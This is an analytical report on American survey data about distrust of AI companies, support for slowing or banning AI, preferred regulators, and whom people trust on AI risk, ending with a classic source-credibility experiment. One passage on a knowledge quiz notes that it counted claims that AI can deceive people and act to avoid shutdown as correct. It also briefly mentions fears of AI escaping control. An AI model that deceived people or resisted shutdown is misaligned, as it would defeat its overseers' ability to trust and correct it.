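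The wording probably inflates the total, because the first option combined several complaints and respondents could prefer it while sharing only one. The same survey asked people to tick any statements that were true of their own situation, and 43% ticked one saying that the very wealthy seemed to play by different rules. Neither question mentioned technology, so the answers apply to landlords and oil companies as much as to Musk or Altman.

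Blue Rose Research concludes that voters see the cost of living and AI as "one unified threat", but its surveys do not establish this. Its results on belief in a rigged system and on AI leaders' reassurances come from separate surveys, three months apart, and it does not show whether the same people hold both views.

Comparisons with other powerful groups also suggest that distrust of the tech industry is part of a wider distrust. Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 05.12.2026* (2026) reports an April survey in which 1,000 registered voters picked up to three groups whose influence on US politics concerned them most. About a third picked tech and AI, similar to the shares who picked drug and health insurance companies and Wall Street, and slightly fewer than the 40% who picked oil and gas. In the co/efficient survey, 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, which is higher than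 the level of distrust CNBC found for any executive, although the two samples differ in age.

Amodei has himself attributed the public's negative view of AI to this wider distrust. In an August social media post quoted by Common Dreams, he called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" whose causes "go back decades". As an AI executive, he has an obvious reason to prefer causes that predate his company, but he is right that people distrusted tech executives before the events of 2026. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, lists an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate themselves.

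Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (July 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans thought Big Tech companies and their chief executives had too much political power. The Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology firms, paid for the survey and would benefit from limits on the large ones. The question covered companies and executives together, so the result doesn't show whether people would mind the companies less under different owners.

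Donald Trump's closeness to the industry makes the concern partly political. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reports that 49% of registered voters thought Trump was pursuing a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policies, according to a poll by Morning Consult and the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group. Many Republicans are also worried about Big Tech. When Fox News asked voters whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country, more chose Big Tech, and Republicans were evenly split. Chris Anderson, a Democratic pollster who helps run the Fox News poll, thinks AI has led voters to worry that institutions outside public control have too much power.

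Interviews provide the plainest evidence that people connect these worries to AI. In April 2026 YouGov had an AI system interview 1,184 Americans, starting with what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. About 32% talked about corporate responsibility, including profit motives, and 19% about governance and power. One woman aged between 25 and 34 said the companies should have no part in writing the rules, because she did not trust them to make decisions "not influenced by profits". Another, aged 55 or over, said she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine, but she did not want "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman determining how my government should act". The participants had volunteered to talk to an AI interviewer, so the percentages don't describe the whole country, and people who refuse to use AI were probably missing.

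Asked who should pay for AI's effects, people choose the companies profiting from it more often than the rich in general. Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people in March 2026 how the government should fund a programme to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. About half (49%) chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, while 27% preferred a tax on everyone with more than $50 million in assets. Trump and Harris voters chose the company tax at similar rates (50% and 47%), although they disagree over whether the system is rigged. Because the question was about harm done by AI, the company tax was the natural answer, and many people who chose it may also want to tax billionaires.

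## Whether distrust of the industry raises support for safety measures

Distrust of AI companies could raise support for safety measures by leading people to expect harm from AI, or to doubt that the companies will police themselves, and so to want somebody outside the industry to set the rules. CBS News made this argument in *Will AI harm humans?*, which reported on a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults in September 2026. It wrote that people tended not to think the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, "which leads to a wider call for government restrictions". The survey collected both opinions in the same interview, so it can't show that one led to the other.

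Any of the steps could fail. Someone may think a company is greedy but its chatbot is harmless. Someone else may fear AI and distrust the companies, yet believe that Congress would make things worse.

### From distrust to a demand for rules

People who distrust the industry to regulate itself do not always support a government regulator. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, but according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), only 56% of the 1,001 voters supported having a federal agency do it, while 14% did not. At least 26% of voters therefore distrusted the executives without supporting the agency, though many of them must have been undecided rather than opposed.

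Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, told Vox in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* that people distrust self-regulation because of what they learned from a decade of crises caused by technology. If West is right, much of the distrust is older than people's opinions about AI, so those opinions can't have caused it.

Gallup found that Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose between 2023 and 2025, but worry about AI grew over the same period. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 63% of the 1,001 registered voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The comparison is rough because Gallup asked about all businesses and Fox News polled only voters, but it counts against the idea that fear of AI rises and falls mainly with trust in the industry.

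People who expect harm from AI will ask for more rules only if they also think the existing ones are too weak. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union was still debating its AI law. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate, and also on their politics. The survey had no question about trust in companies.

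Most Americans think the existing rules on AI are too weak, and the more they fear AI, the more likely they are to think so. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. Among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected the impact to be very positive. The optimists who wanted more regulation can hardly have been motivated mainly by fear.

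### A survey that measured trust, fear and support together

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. It uses data from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs to track attitudes to AI. The sample was 1,099 US adults from online panels, surveyed between May and July 2023 and chosen to match the population on age, sex, race, education, income and region.

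Three questions made up the measure of industry trust:

- How far did respondents trust companies, as one of the parts of AI systems?
- Did they trust the creators of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to put safety over profits?
- Did they trust the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions?

The three questions cover general trust, goodwill and ability. Respondents answered the first on a scale from 1 to 7. For the other two, Bullock and colleagues counted "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, then averaged all three answers. Respondents' average score was 3.3, somewhat below the midpoint of 4.

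They also measured support for two policies, each time averaging three statements that people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The slowdown measure covered support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation, which was reverse-scored. The ban measure covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such AI, and on sentient robots or AIs (those able to feel). Both averages were close to 4.75, so the typical respondent leaned slightly towards each policy.

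Bullock and colleagues then estimated how support varied with trust among people of similar age, sex, race, income, education, politics and exposure to AI. In a second estimate, they also held constant how risky people thought AI was, measured by four statements about harm to the respondent, people in the USA, future generations and the survival of humanity. The table shows the difference in support, in SDs, associated with a one-SD higher score on each attitude.

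| | Slowdown | Slowdown, same perceived risk | Ban | Ban, same perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

People who trusted the companies more were less supportive of a slowdown, as the argument predicts, but the difference is small. One SD of slowdown support is 1.56 points on the seven-point scale, so the difference of 0.27 SD is about 0.42 points. Among people who saw the same amount of risk in AI, it is 0.14 SD, or about 0.22 points. The predicted gap between someone who gave the most trusting answers possible and someone who gave the least trusting is about 1.4 points, or 0.7 if they saw the same amount of risk.

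The association with support for a ban is weaker still, at 0.11 SD (0.18 points), and it disappears among people who see the same amount of risk. The plausible range for that last estimate is −0.02 to 0.12 SD, which leaves little room for the expected negative association. As a check, Bullock and colleagues also measured trust in government with one question instead of three. Industry trust then had no significant association with support for a ban, even before they accounted for perceived risk.

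Perceived risk predicted support far better than trust did. A one-SD increase in perceived risk was associated with about 0.76 points more support for a slowdown and 0.96 points more for a ban. Some of this is expected because the risk and policy questions overlap. Someone who agrees that AI is likely to cause human extinction has nearly said that nobody should build AI smarter than humans. But the risk questions also covered personal harm, and wording alone can't explain such a large difference between the two predictors.

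Holding perceived risk constant shrinks the association between industry trust and support for a slowdown by 0.13 SD, and each additional SD of perceived risk goes with 0.49 SD more support. Together, these figures imply that one SD more trust goes with about 0.27 SD less perceived risk (0.13 ÷ 0.49). The figures for a ban give the same estimate (0.16 ÷ 0.59). People who distrust the companies therefore tend to expect more harm, though many of them are not especially afraid and many people who trust the companies are.

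A larger and more recent study, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. It analysed answers from 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who thought AI was risky or knew more about it agreed more strongly that "AI requires regulation".

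The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lundgren and Tallberg also held perceived risk constant, so their result should be compared with Bullock and colleagues' 0.14 rather than the 0.27. They also asked about regulation in general, and a person who trusts OpenAI might well agree that AI requires regulation, as OpenAI has said, but still oppose slowing AI down. Finally, an average over seven countries could hide an association that exists only in the United States.

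### Which came first

None of this shows that distrust caused anybody to support a slowdown, and Bullock and colleagues say that their data could not test causes. People who trust companies also tend to trust governments, which makes the effect of industry distrust hard to isolate. The correlation between industry trust and a single question on trust in governments was 0.68. (It was 0.50 with the three-question measure in the table, which also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI.) Part of the correlation may come from a general readiness to trust, and part from a habit of choosing high or low numbers, since respondents rated companies and governments on the same sliding scale. Holding trust in government constant removes some of both effects, but the result then depends on the unusual people who trust one institution much more than the other.

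A third of the trust measure also overlaps with the fear of AI it is supposed to help explain. Someone who doubts that an AI's creators can control all its future versions is expressing fear of AI as much as judging a company. That person will probably score high on perceived risk too, and would probably favour a slowdown even if they fully trusted the engineers' intentions.

People's feelings about AI may also affect how much they trust the companies that make it. A graphic designer who hates AI because it has taken her clients may come to think badly of those companies. Poortinga and Pidgeon tested this idea in 2005 with British survey data on genetically modified food. They concluded that trust in the regulation of the food's risks was better understood as a consequence of how acceptable people found the food than as a cause. Their study concerned trust in regulation more than trust in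 manufacturers, but the same reasoning applies to both, because people with a settled feeling about a technology can draw on that feeling when asked about almost anyone connected with it.

How to interpret the estimate that holds perceived risk constant depends on which of these accounts is right. If distrust comes first, it may raise support partly by making people more afraid. For example, a man might stop trusting AI companies after one of them leaks his data, begin to fear what they will release next, and so favour a slowdown. Comparing him with a trusting person who is just as afraid leaves out the part of distrust's effect that came through fear. In that case, 0.27 SD is the better estimate of the whole effect, and 0.14 SD covers only the part that did not come through fear.

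If fear comes first, someone might read that AI could escape human control, decide that it should slow down, and trust the companies less for pressing on. Fear would then have caused both the distrust and the support for a slowdown. In that case, the 0.27 includes some of fear's effect, and the 0.14 is closer to the true effect of distrust. Distrust would have no detectable effect on support for a ban.

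If a general dislike of AI causes the distrust, the fear and the wish to slow AI down, neither number measures an effect of distrust, and the true effect could be zero. It could also be larger than 0.27, because Bullock and colleagues held trust in AI technologies constant throughout, and distrust of a company may well raise support for a slowdown by making people distrust its products. With nothing held constant, the correlation between industry trust and slowdown support was −0.41. The evidence is therefore compatible with any effect from zero to about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale for each SD decrease in trust.

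More elaborate statistics don't solve this problem. Cremaschi and colleagues used a computer to search for the network of influences among German opinions that best fitted the data, but they first ruled out some influences, such as any effect of an opinion about AI on a person's politics. Those restrictions are sensible, but they mean that some of the directions of influence in the finished network were assumptions rather than findings.

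Interviewing the same people repeatedly would give better evidence. If people who lost trust in the companies in spring supported a slowdown more by autumn, while those who kept their trust did not, distrust would be a more likely cause. The AIMS survey has not yet provided this evidence. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that support for banning sentience-related technologies rose between 2021 and 2023, but the trust questions that Bullock and colleagues used come only from the 2023 supplement. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave and supplement in 2025, but describes only the 2021 and 2023 results as published.

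The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 adults in early 2026 and again that summer. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The Center didn't ask about trust in AI companies in either round, so its data can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones losing trust in the industry.

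### How much difference distrust could make in 2026

By autumn 2026, support for some safety measures was so broad that more distrust could hardly raise it. In a national poll that Quinnipiac University released on 30 September, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 91% said guardrails for AI were very or somewhat important. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had not much or none.

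These totals limit how much distrust can matter. Only 14% of adults did not support the standards. If all of them were among the 24% who trusted the companies' leaders, support would be about 42% among the trusting and 100% among everyone else, the widest gap possible with these totals. With that gap, support would rise by less than 6 points if another tenth of the population lost trust and adopted the views of the distrustful. If the companies instead doubled the number of people who trusted their leaders, and the newcomers were as sceptical of regulation as those who trust them now, support would fall to 72%. The real gap is almost certainly narrower, so the changes would be smaller.

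Distrust could have more influence on support for proposals that demand greater sacrifices. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, and 47% chose slowing down. In an October Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents called the pace too fast and 30% called it fine, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The samples differ, but the 15-point difference suggests that concern has grown.

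Support for pausing AI development depends heavily on how the question is worded. Blaze Media reported that in Politico's mid-September survey of 2,064 adults, 48% favoured a pause to reduce the risks, 31% favoured carrying on and 22% did not know. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against unsafe AI, had found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Some of the extra support may have come from people who liked that the pause would end once AI was proven safe.

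Most voters appear to want AI regulated but not banned. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters in a June poll of 1,007 preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. Most of the poll's policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which is a harder test than asking whether people favour safety. However, the institute campaigns for such safeguards, and its sample came from volunteer panels. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of respondents to a Rutgers University survey favoured stricter government oversight. This is well below Quinnipiac's 86%, perhaps because only the Rutgers question mentioned the government.

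Distrust could therefore still change the balance of opinion only on the more divisive measures. But in Bullock and colleagues' study, distrust had the weakest association with support for the strictest measure, a ban. People seem to need to fear AI itself, not just distrust the companies, before they want to ban it.

Support for slowing AI down has also become harder to interpret as opposition to the industry. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In the poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, while 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad one. At least 18% therefore had this worry without calling a slowdown good. By then the leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents had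 followed that news. People who distrusted the companies had an obvious reason to favour a slowdown in 2023, but by September 2026 they might have wondered what the companies stood to gain from one.

### Distrust of government and the choice of regulator

People who want outside rules must trust somebody to write them, and most Americans doubt the government too. In the February survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, so at least 26% doubted both. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023.

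Doubt about government regulation depends partly on who is in power. Pew found more of it among Democrats than among Republicans, although Democrats are more likely to want regulation. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports a poll in which most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would do this, while Republicans were divided. In the summer of 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. Low confidence in the present government evidently does not stop people from wanting it to do more. The two may even be the same complaint, since people can lose confidence in a government because it regulates too little.

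Bullock and colleagues concluded that people with more trust in government favour regulation more, but this holds only when comparing people with the same level of trust in companies and AI. Without any adjustment, people with more trust in governments were *less* keen on a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28 for the single question on trust, because they also tended to trust companies and AI, and that kind of trust goes with less support. Among people with the same trust in companies and AI, more trust in government went with more support, by 0.09 SD on the single question and 0.23 SD on the three-question measure. The larger figure partly reflects a belief that governments have the power to regulate AI, which people can hold without trusting them to use it well. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries, trust in government had no significant association with support for regulation.

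Distrust of government seems to have more effect on which regulator people choose. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured careful development of AI. Asked who should regulate it, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first only because support for government was split among three options, which together drew 61%. Even so, more than a quarter of voters chose the industry at a time when most people distrusted it.

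Balara notes that women and younger voters leaned towards leaving regulation to the industry, while men and voters over 65 leaned towards Congress. But women and voters under 30 were also more likely to want a slower pace. If distrust of the companies were driving the demand for caution, the most cautious groups should have been the least willing to leave regulation to the industry. Some respondents may have read the question as asking who has a duty to keep AI safe, and chosen the industry because they hold companies responsible for the safety of their own products.

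Whom people choose to oversee AI depends heavily on the options they are given. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered a choice between the federal government and the states in early 2026, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. The Future of Life Institute included scientific bodies when it asked who should determine the development of advanced AI. Its respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations at the top, with technology companies fourth. The same preference for scientific bodies may partly explain the popularity of "independent safety standards" in Quinnipiac's poll, because respondents could imagine whichever standard-setter they trusted.

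Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment better shows how much the choice of regulator matters to people, because respondents had to weigh it against other features of a proposal. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that put innovation first. Giving authority to government rather than private actors had only about a quarter as much effect on their choices. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. On average, people still rated the less popular versions above the midpoint of the scale, so many of those who would prefer a government regulator would accept rules from another body.

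Political parties have not gained from the industry's poor reputation either. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that Donald Trump was letting the companies "do whatever they want". She wanted protection for children and privacy but did not expect the Democrats to do better.

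## Whom people say they believe about AI risk

People can believe what someone says about the dangers of AI without trusting them to manage those dangers. For example, a person might accept an engineer's account of how a chatbot fails but not want the engineer's employer to decide when the chatbot is safe to sell. When pollsters ask whom people trust for information, rather than whose conduct they trust, scientists usually get high ratings and AI companies get low ones.

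The most direct evidence comes from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online, reaching them by text message and through a panel, and asked whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities came first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. About one in five people trusted nobody, and this answer was more common among people who had never used AI (35%), Republican women (31%), conservatives (29%) and rural residents (29%).

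The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% of respondents named AI researchers or international bodies, and that companies and their leaders scored "significantly lower". If about 20% trusted nobody, then about one person in ten trusted only other sources.

The institute has a stake in these results. It is itself a non-profit that works on AI, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* notes that the institute led an open letter calling for a pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. The survey behind these results also described AI that could match or exceed human experts, named companies trying to build it, and asked people to rate dangers that included human extinction. The trust results come at the end of Bryson Gillette's report. If the questions came in the same order, some respondents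 would have had those dangers in mind when they judged the companies.

A group with ties to the industry also found that people preferred scientists. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll from May 2026 in which 54% trusted independent scientists a lot or some to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% for the general public and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia helped sponsor the network's gala that year, so the network had no obvious reason to favor scientists over executives. However, the poll measured trust to make decisions, so it supports the institute's ranking only indirectly.

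Scientists are not necessarily the most trusted messengers when surveys also ask about ordinary people. In a survey of 5,000 people in five countries, Edelman (2025) found that 78% of Americans trusted "someone like me" to tell the truth about generative AI. Fortune (2025) reports that people trusted "someone like me" about twice as much, on average, as a chief executive or government leader. But people can trust someone to be honest about AI without thinking that person has the expertise to give guidance on its safety.

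### The sources people use

In Bryson Gillette's survey, people's top sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. None of these was among the four sources they most trusted for guidance.

The gap is probably narrower than it looks, because one list mostly describes channels and the other describes people. A professor's warning can reach someone through a newspaper interview or a YouTube clip, and a science communicator may also be a researcher. Many people also trust local news. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* describes a November 2025 survey in which 51% trusted information from local television and 47% trusted local newspapers, compared with 31% for the US government. But the question was about information in general, and people may trust the same outlets less on AI.

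Researchers who want to reach the public directly also have to choose the right platform. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,066 American adults in September and October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists*. About 62% used YouTube every day and 54% used Facebook, while 49% never used X and 86% never used Bluesky. Only 31% thought scientists enjoyed interacting with the public.

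Whom people rely on also varies with how much they know about AI. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. The top-scoring quarter got their information mainly from science communicators and traditional news, and everyone else mainly from social media and traditional news. The lowest scorers, 15% of the sample, trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

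The quiz scores partly measure suspicion of AI, so they don't by themselves show that learning about AI makes people trust the companies less. The quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who simply assumes the worst about AI would get both questions right.

The 17% who wanted AI as capable as human experts to be developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible were more likely than others to get information from AI companies. People who opposed developing such AI under current conditions were more likely to seek no information about AI.

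### AI scientists compared with other scientists

AI researchers look highly trusted in the institute's ranking, but they do worse when compared with other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of a probability-based panel run for the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The surveys covered climate science in November 2023 (1,538 adults), then AI science and science in general in February 2024 (1,555 adults) and February 2025 (1,716).

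Respondents rated 13 statements covering five dimensions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average score for each dimension, and a higher score is always more favourable.

| Dimension | What the statements covered | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Competence, trustworthiness, sharing the respondent's values | 3.10 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
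| Prudence | Not feeling superior, causing unintended consequences or cutting corners | 2.61 | 2.84 | 3.05 |
| Unbiasedness | Reaching unbiased conclusions, overcoming bias | 2.78 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| Self-correction | Catching mistakes, taking responsibility, preventing fraud | 3.06 | 3.17 | 3.10 |
| Benefit | Helping the country and people like the respondent | 3.36 | 3.88 | 3.40 |

AI scores lowest on every dimension, although its differences from climate science on self-correction and benefit could be due to chance. Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall result to one part of prudence, the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. AI scored 2.33 on that statement in 2025 and 2.26 in 2024, the two lowest scores for any field on any statement. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* gives the wording used for science in general, that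 it "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones".

AI scientists score worst on prudence, but people think scientists in general are somewhat imprudent too, so the gap between the two groups is only 0.23 points. The gap is about twice as large on credibility, unbiasedness and benefit. Among single statements, the gap is widest on trustworthiness (0.59), compared with 0.52 on unintended consequences and only 0.26 on competence. People seem fairly sure that AI scientists know what they are doing, but much less sure that they are honest or share the public's values. The prudence gap between AI scientists and climate scientists is larger, at 0.44, but no larger than the credibility gap between them.

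These results are compatible with the institute's ranking. AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, almost exactly the middle of the scale, but that can be enough to rank first on a list that also includes AI companies.

A low prudence score need not make a researcher's warning less believable either. The statement about unintended consequences is about the effects of the science, not whether scientists tell the truth about it. Someone who thinks AI creates new problems will give AI scientists a low prudence score, but may be especially ready to believe a professor who says AI is dangerous. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that most Americans (69.5%) expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences.

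People can also see scientists as dangerous without disliking them. *The Immoral Landscape?* reports that participants thought scientists valued knowledge and exploration over morality and were potentially more dangerous than ordinary people, but did not think they were bad or mad.

### Professors and company employees

Another possible explanation is that people had different scientists in mind. The institute's survey specified researchers at universities or non-profits. Walter and colleagues asked the same questions about each field of science and left respondents to imagine where AI scientists work, so some may have pictured a professor and others an engineer at OpenAI.

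Most people have little personal knowledge of scientists to draw on when they say whom they believe about AI risk. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that most of the public cannot name a living scientist and sees scientists mainly in the news, films and television. If the news about AI mostly features companies, many people will think of a company employee when asked about AI scientists.

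AI scientists trailed scientists in general by more on trustworthiness than on competence, and by 0.45 points on reaching unbiased conclusions. This would be expected if people assumed that employers paid AI scientists to reach particular conclusions. According to Edelman, as reported by Fortune (2024), the public trusts scientists because it sees them as relatively independent of money and politics. Companies that recruit scientists to reassure the public may therefore make those scientists less persuasive by damaging their independence.

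There is also evidence against this explanation. When Zhang and Dafoe named the employer in 2018, confidence in university researchers was only six points higher than confidence in tech companies, though the gap may have widened as the companies grew. Employers also don't readily explain why people rate AI as less beneficial than science in general, since people might doubt the value of a chatbot whoever built it. Pollsters could test the explanation by asking half of a sample about AI scientists at universities and the other half about AI scientists at companies.

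### Party differences in trust in scientists

Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to see AI as risky, but they differ more on whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Eom and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin surveyed 2,519 American adults between 7 and 16 October 2025. They found that 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society.

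The companion report by Mackey and colleagues combined the AI survey with two others, on gene editing and on brain tissue grown in laboratories. Across all three, 68% of Democrats agreed that scientists generally act in the public's best interests, compared with 43% of independents and 35% of Republicans. The gap between the parties is fairly new. Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, found that fifty years ago Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did.

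These figures are for scientists in general, and politics seems to matter much less for AI scientists. Walter and colleagues combined the five dimensions into a single score. In 2025, liberals rated science in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but AI science only 0.28 points higher. For climate science in 2023, the gap was 1.32 points. Ideology and news habits together accounted for 7% of the variation in opinions of AI science in 2025, compared with 38% for science in general.

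Liberals and conservatives mostly agree about AI science because liberals are much less enthusiastic about it than about science in general. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 0.85 points for science to 0.28 for AI science, so liberals' ratings must have dropped by 0.57 points more than conservatives' did. The narrow gap therefore does not mean that AI scientists have gained conservatives' trust.

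A professor who warns about AI could therefore face a small or a large partisan divide, depending on whether her audience sees her as an AI scientist or simply as a scientist. The divide may also have grown since Walter and colleagues' last survey. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 22-point gap between the parties on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, though it did not ask about scientists.

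People who trust a scientist's account of AI risk may not trust her views on policy. Mackey and colleagues found that 57% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues, while 43% wanted them to establish the facts and stay out of such debates. Some people who trust university researchers for guidance on AI safety may therefore object if a researcher campaigns for a ban.

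### Whether people know what would persuade them

All these surveys ask people to judge sources in the abstract, and people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds. Someone can name university researchers because the answer sounds respectable, without ever having listened to one. On some questions, many people have no clear opinion. When the Washington AI Network asked whether people would trust the judgement of an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress more on AI regulation, 40% were not sure, 34% chose their member of Congress and 26% chose the executive.

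People also act on information from sources they say they only partly trust. In the same poll, 16% trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information, yet about a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Many of these people may have trusted AI somewhat or asked about something trivial. But 28% of adults had used a chatbot that week to ask about a medical symptom or medication, although 63% trusted doctors more than AI and 16% trusted AI more.

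In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact said they would trust nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with about 20% of all respondents. Something must have made the very concerned group worry, whether it was the news, their own experience of AI or a warning from someone they would not have named in a survey. People's answers about whom they trust may therefore not show who influences them. Finding out whose warnings change minds requires experiments that vary the messenger at random.

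## What experiments show about changing the messenger

Psychologists were randomly varying the messenger in experiments decades before AI companies existed. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) described an experiment in which Yale University students read four short articles on controversies of the day: whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether a practical atomic submarine was yet possible, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas.

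Each article had a version for and a version against, using nearly the same facts. Either version could be attributed to a source that most students trusted or to one that few did. The submarine article was attributed to either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory behind the first atomic bomb, or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Beforehand, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

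Hovland and Weiss hid the experiment's purpose from the students, who first gave their opinions in what looked like a general survey. Five days later a guest lecturer handed out the articles and then a second questionnaire. Four weeks after that, the students answered the same questions again without warning. The main comparison covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions and read four articles each, for a total of 244 readings.

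Students moved towards an article's conclusion more often than away from it. The gap was 23.0 percentage points of all readings when the source was trusted, and 6.6 points when it was distrusted, as *Pravda* was on submarines. The students learned about as much from both kinds of source, answering 84.0% of factual questions correctly after reading trusted sources and 81.5% after reading distrusted ones.

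The gap varied a great deal between topics. The table gives the net change of opinion towards the article.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | A medical journal | 22.6% | A picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Atomic submarines | Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Steel shortage | A planning board's bulletin | 22.9% | An anti-union columnist | −3.8% |
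| Cinemas | *Fortune* magazine | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |

*Pravda* and the anti-union columnist had obvious political motives, and across those two topics the trusted sources did better by about 30 points. The picture magazine and the gossip columnist lacked standing but had no clear reason to mislead anyone, and the trusted sources did better by only about 3 points. A suspect motive may therefore hurt a speaker more than a lack of expertise does. If so, people who warn about a product they sell would be at a disadvantage. The evidence for this is weak, because the pattern was noticed afterwards and rests on about 30 readings per source.

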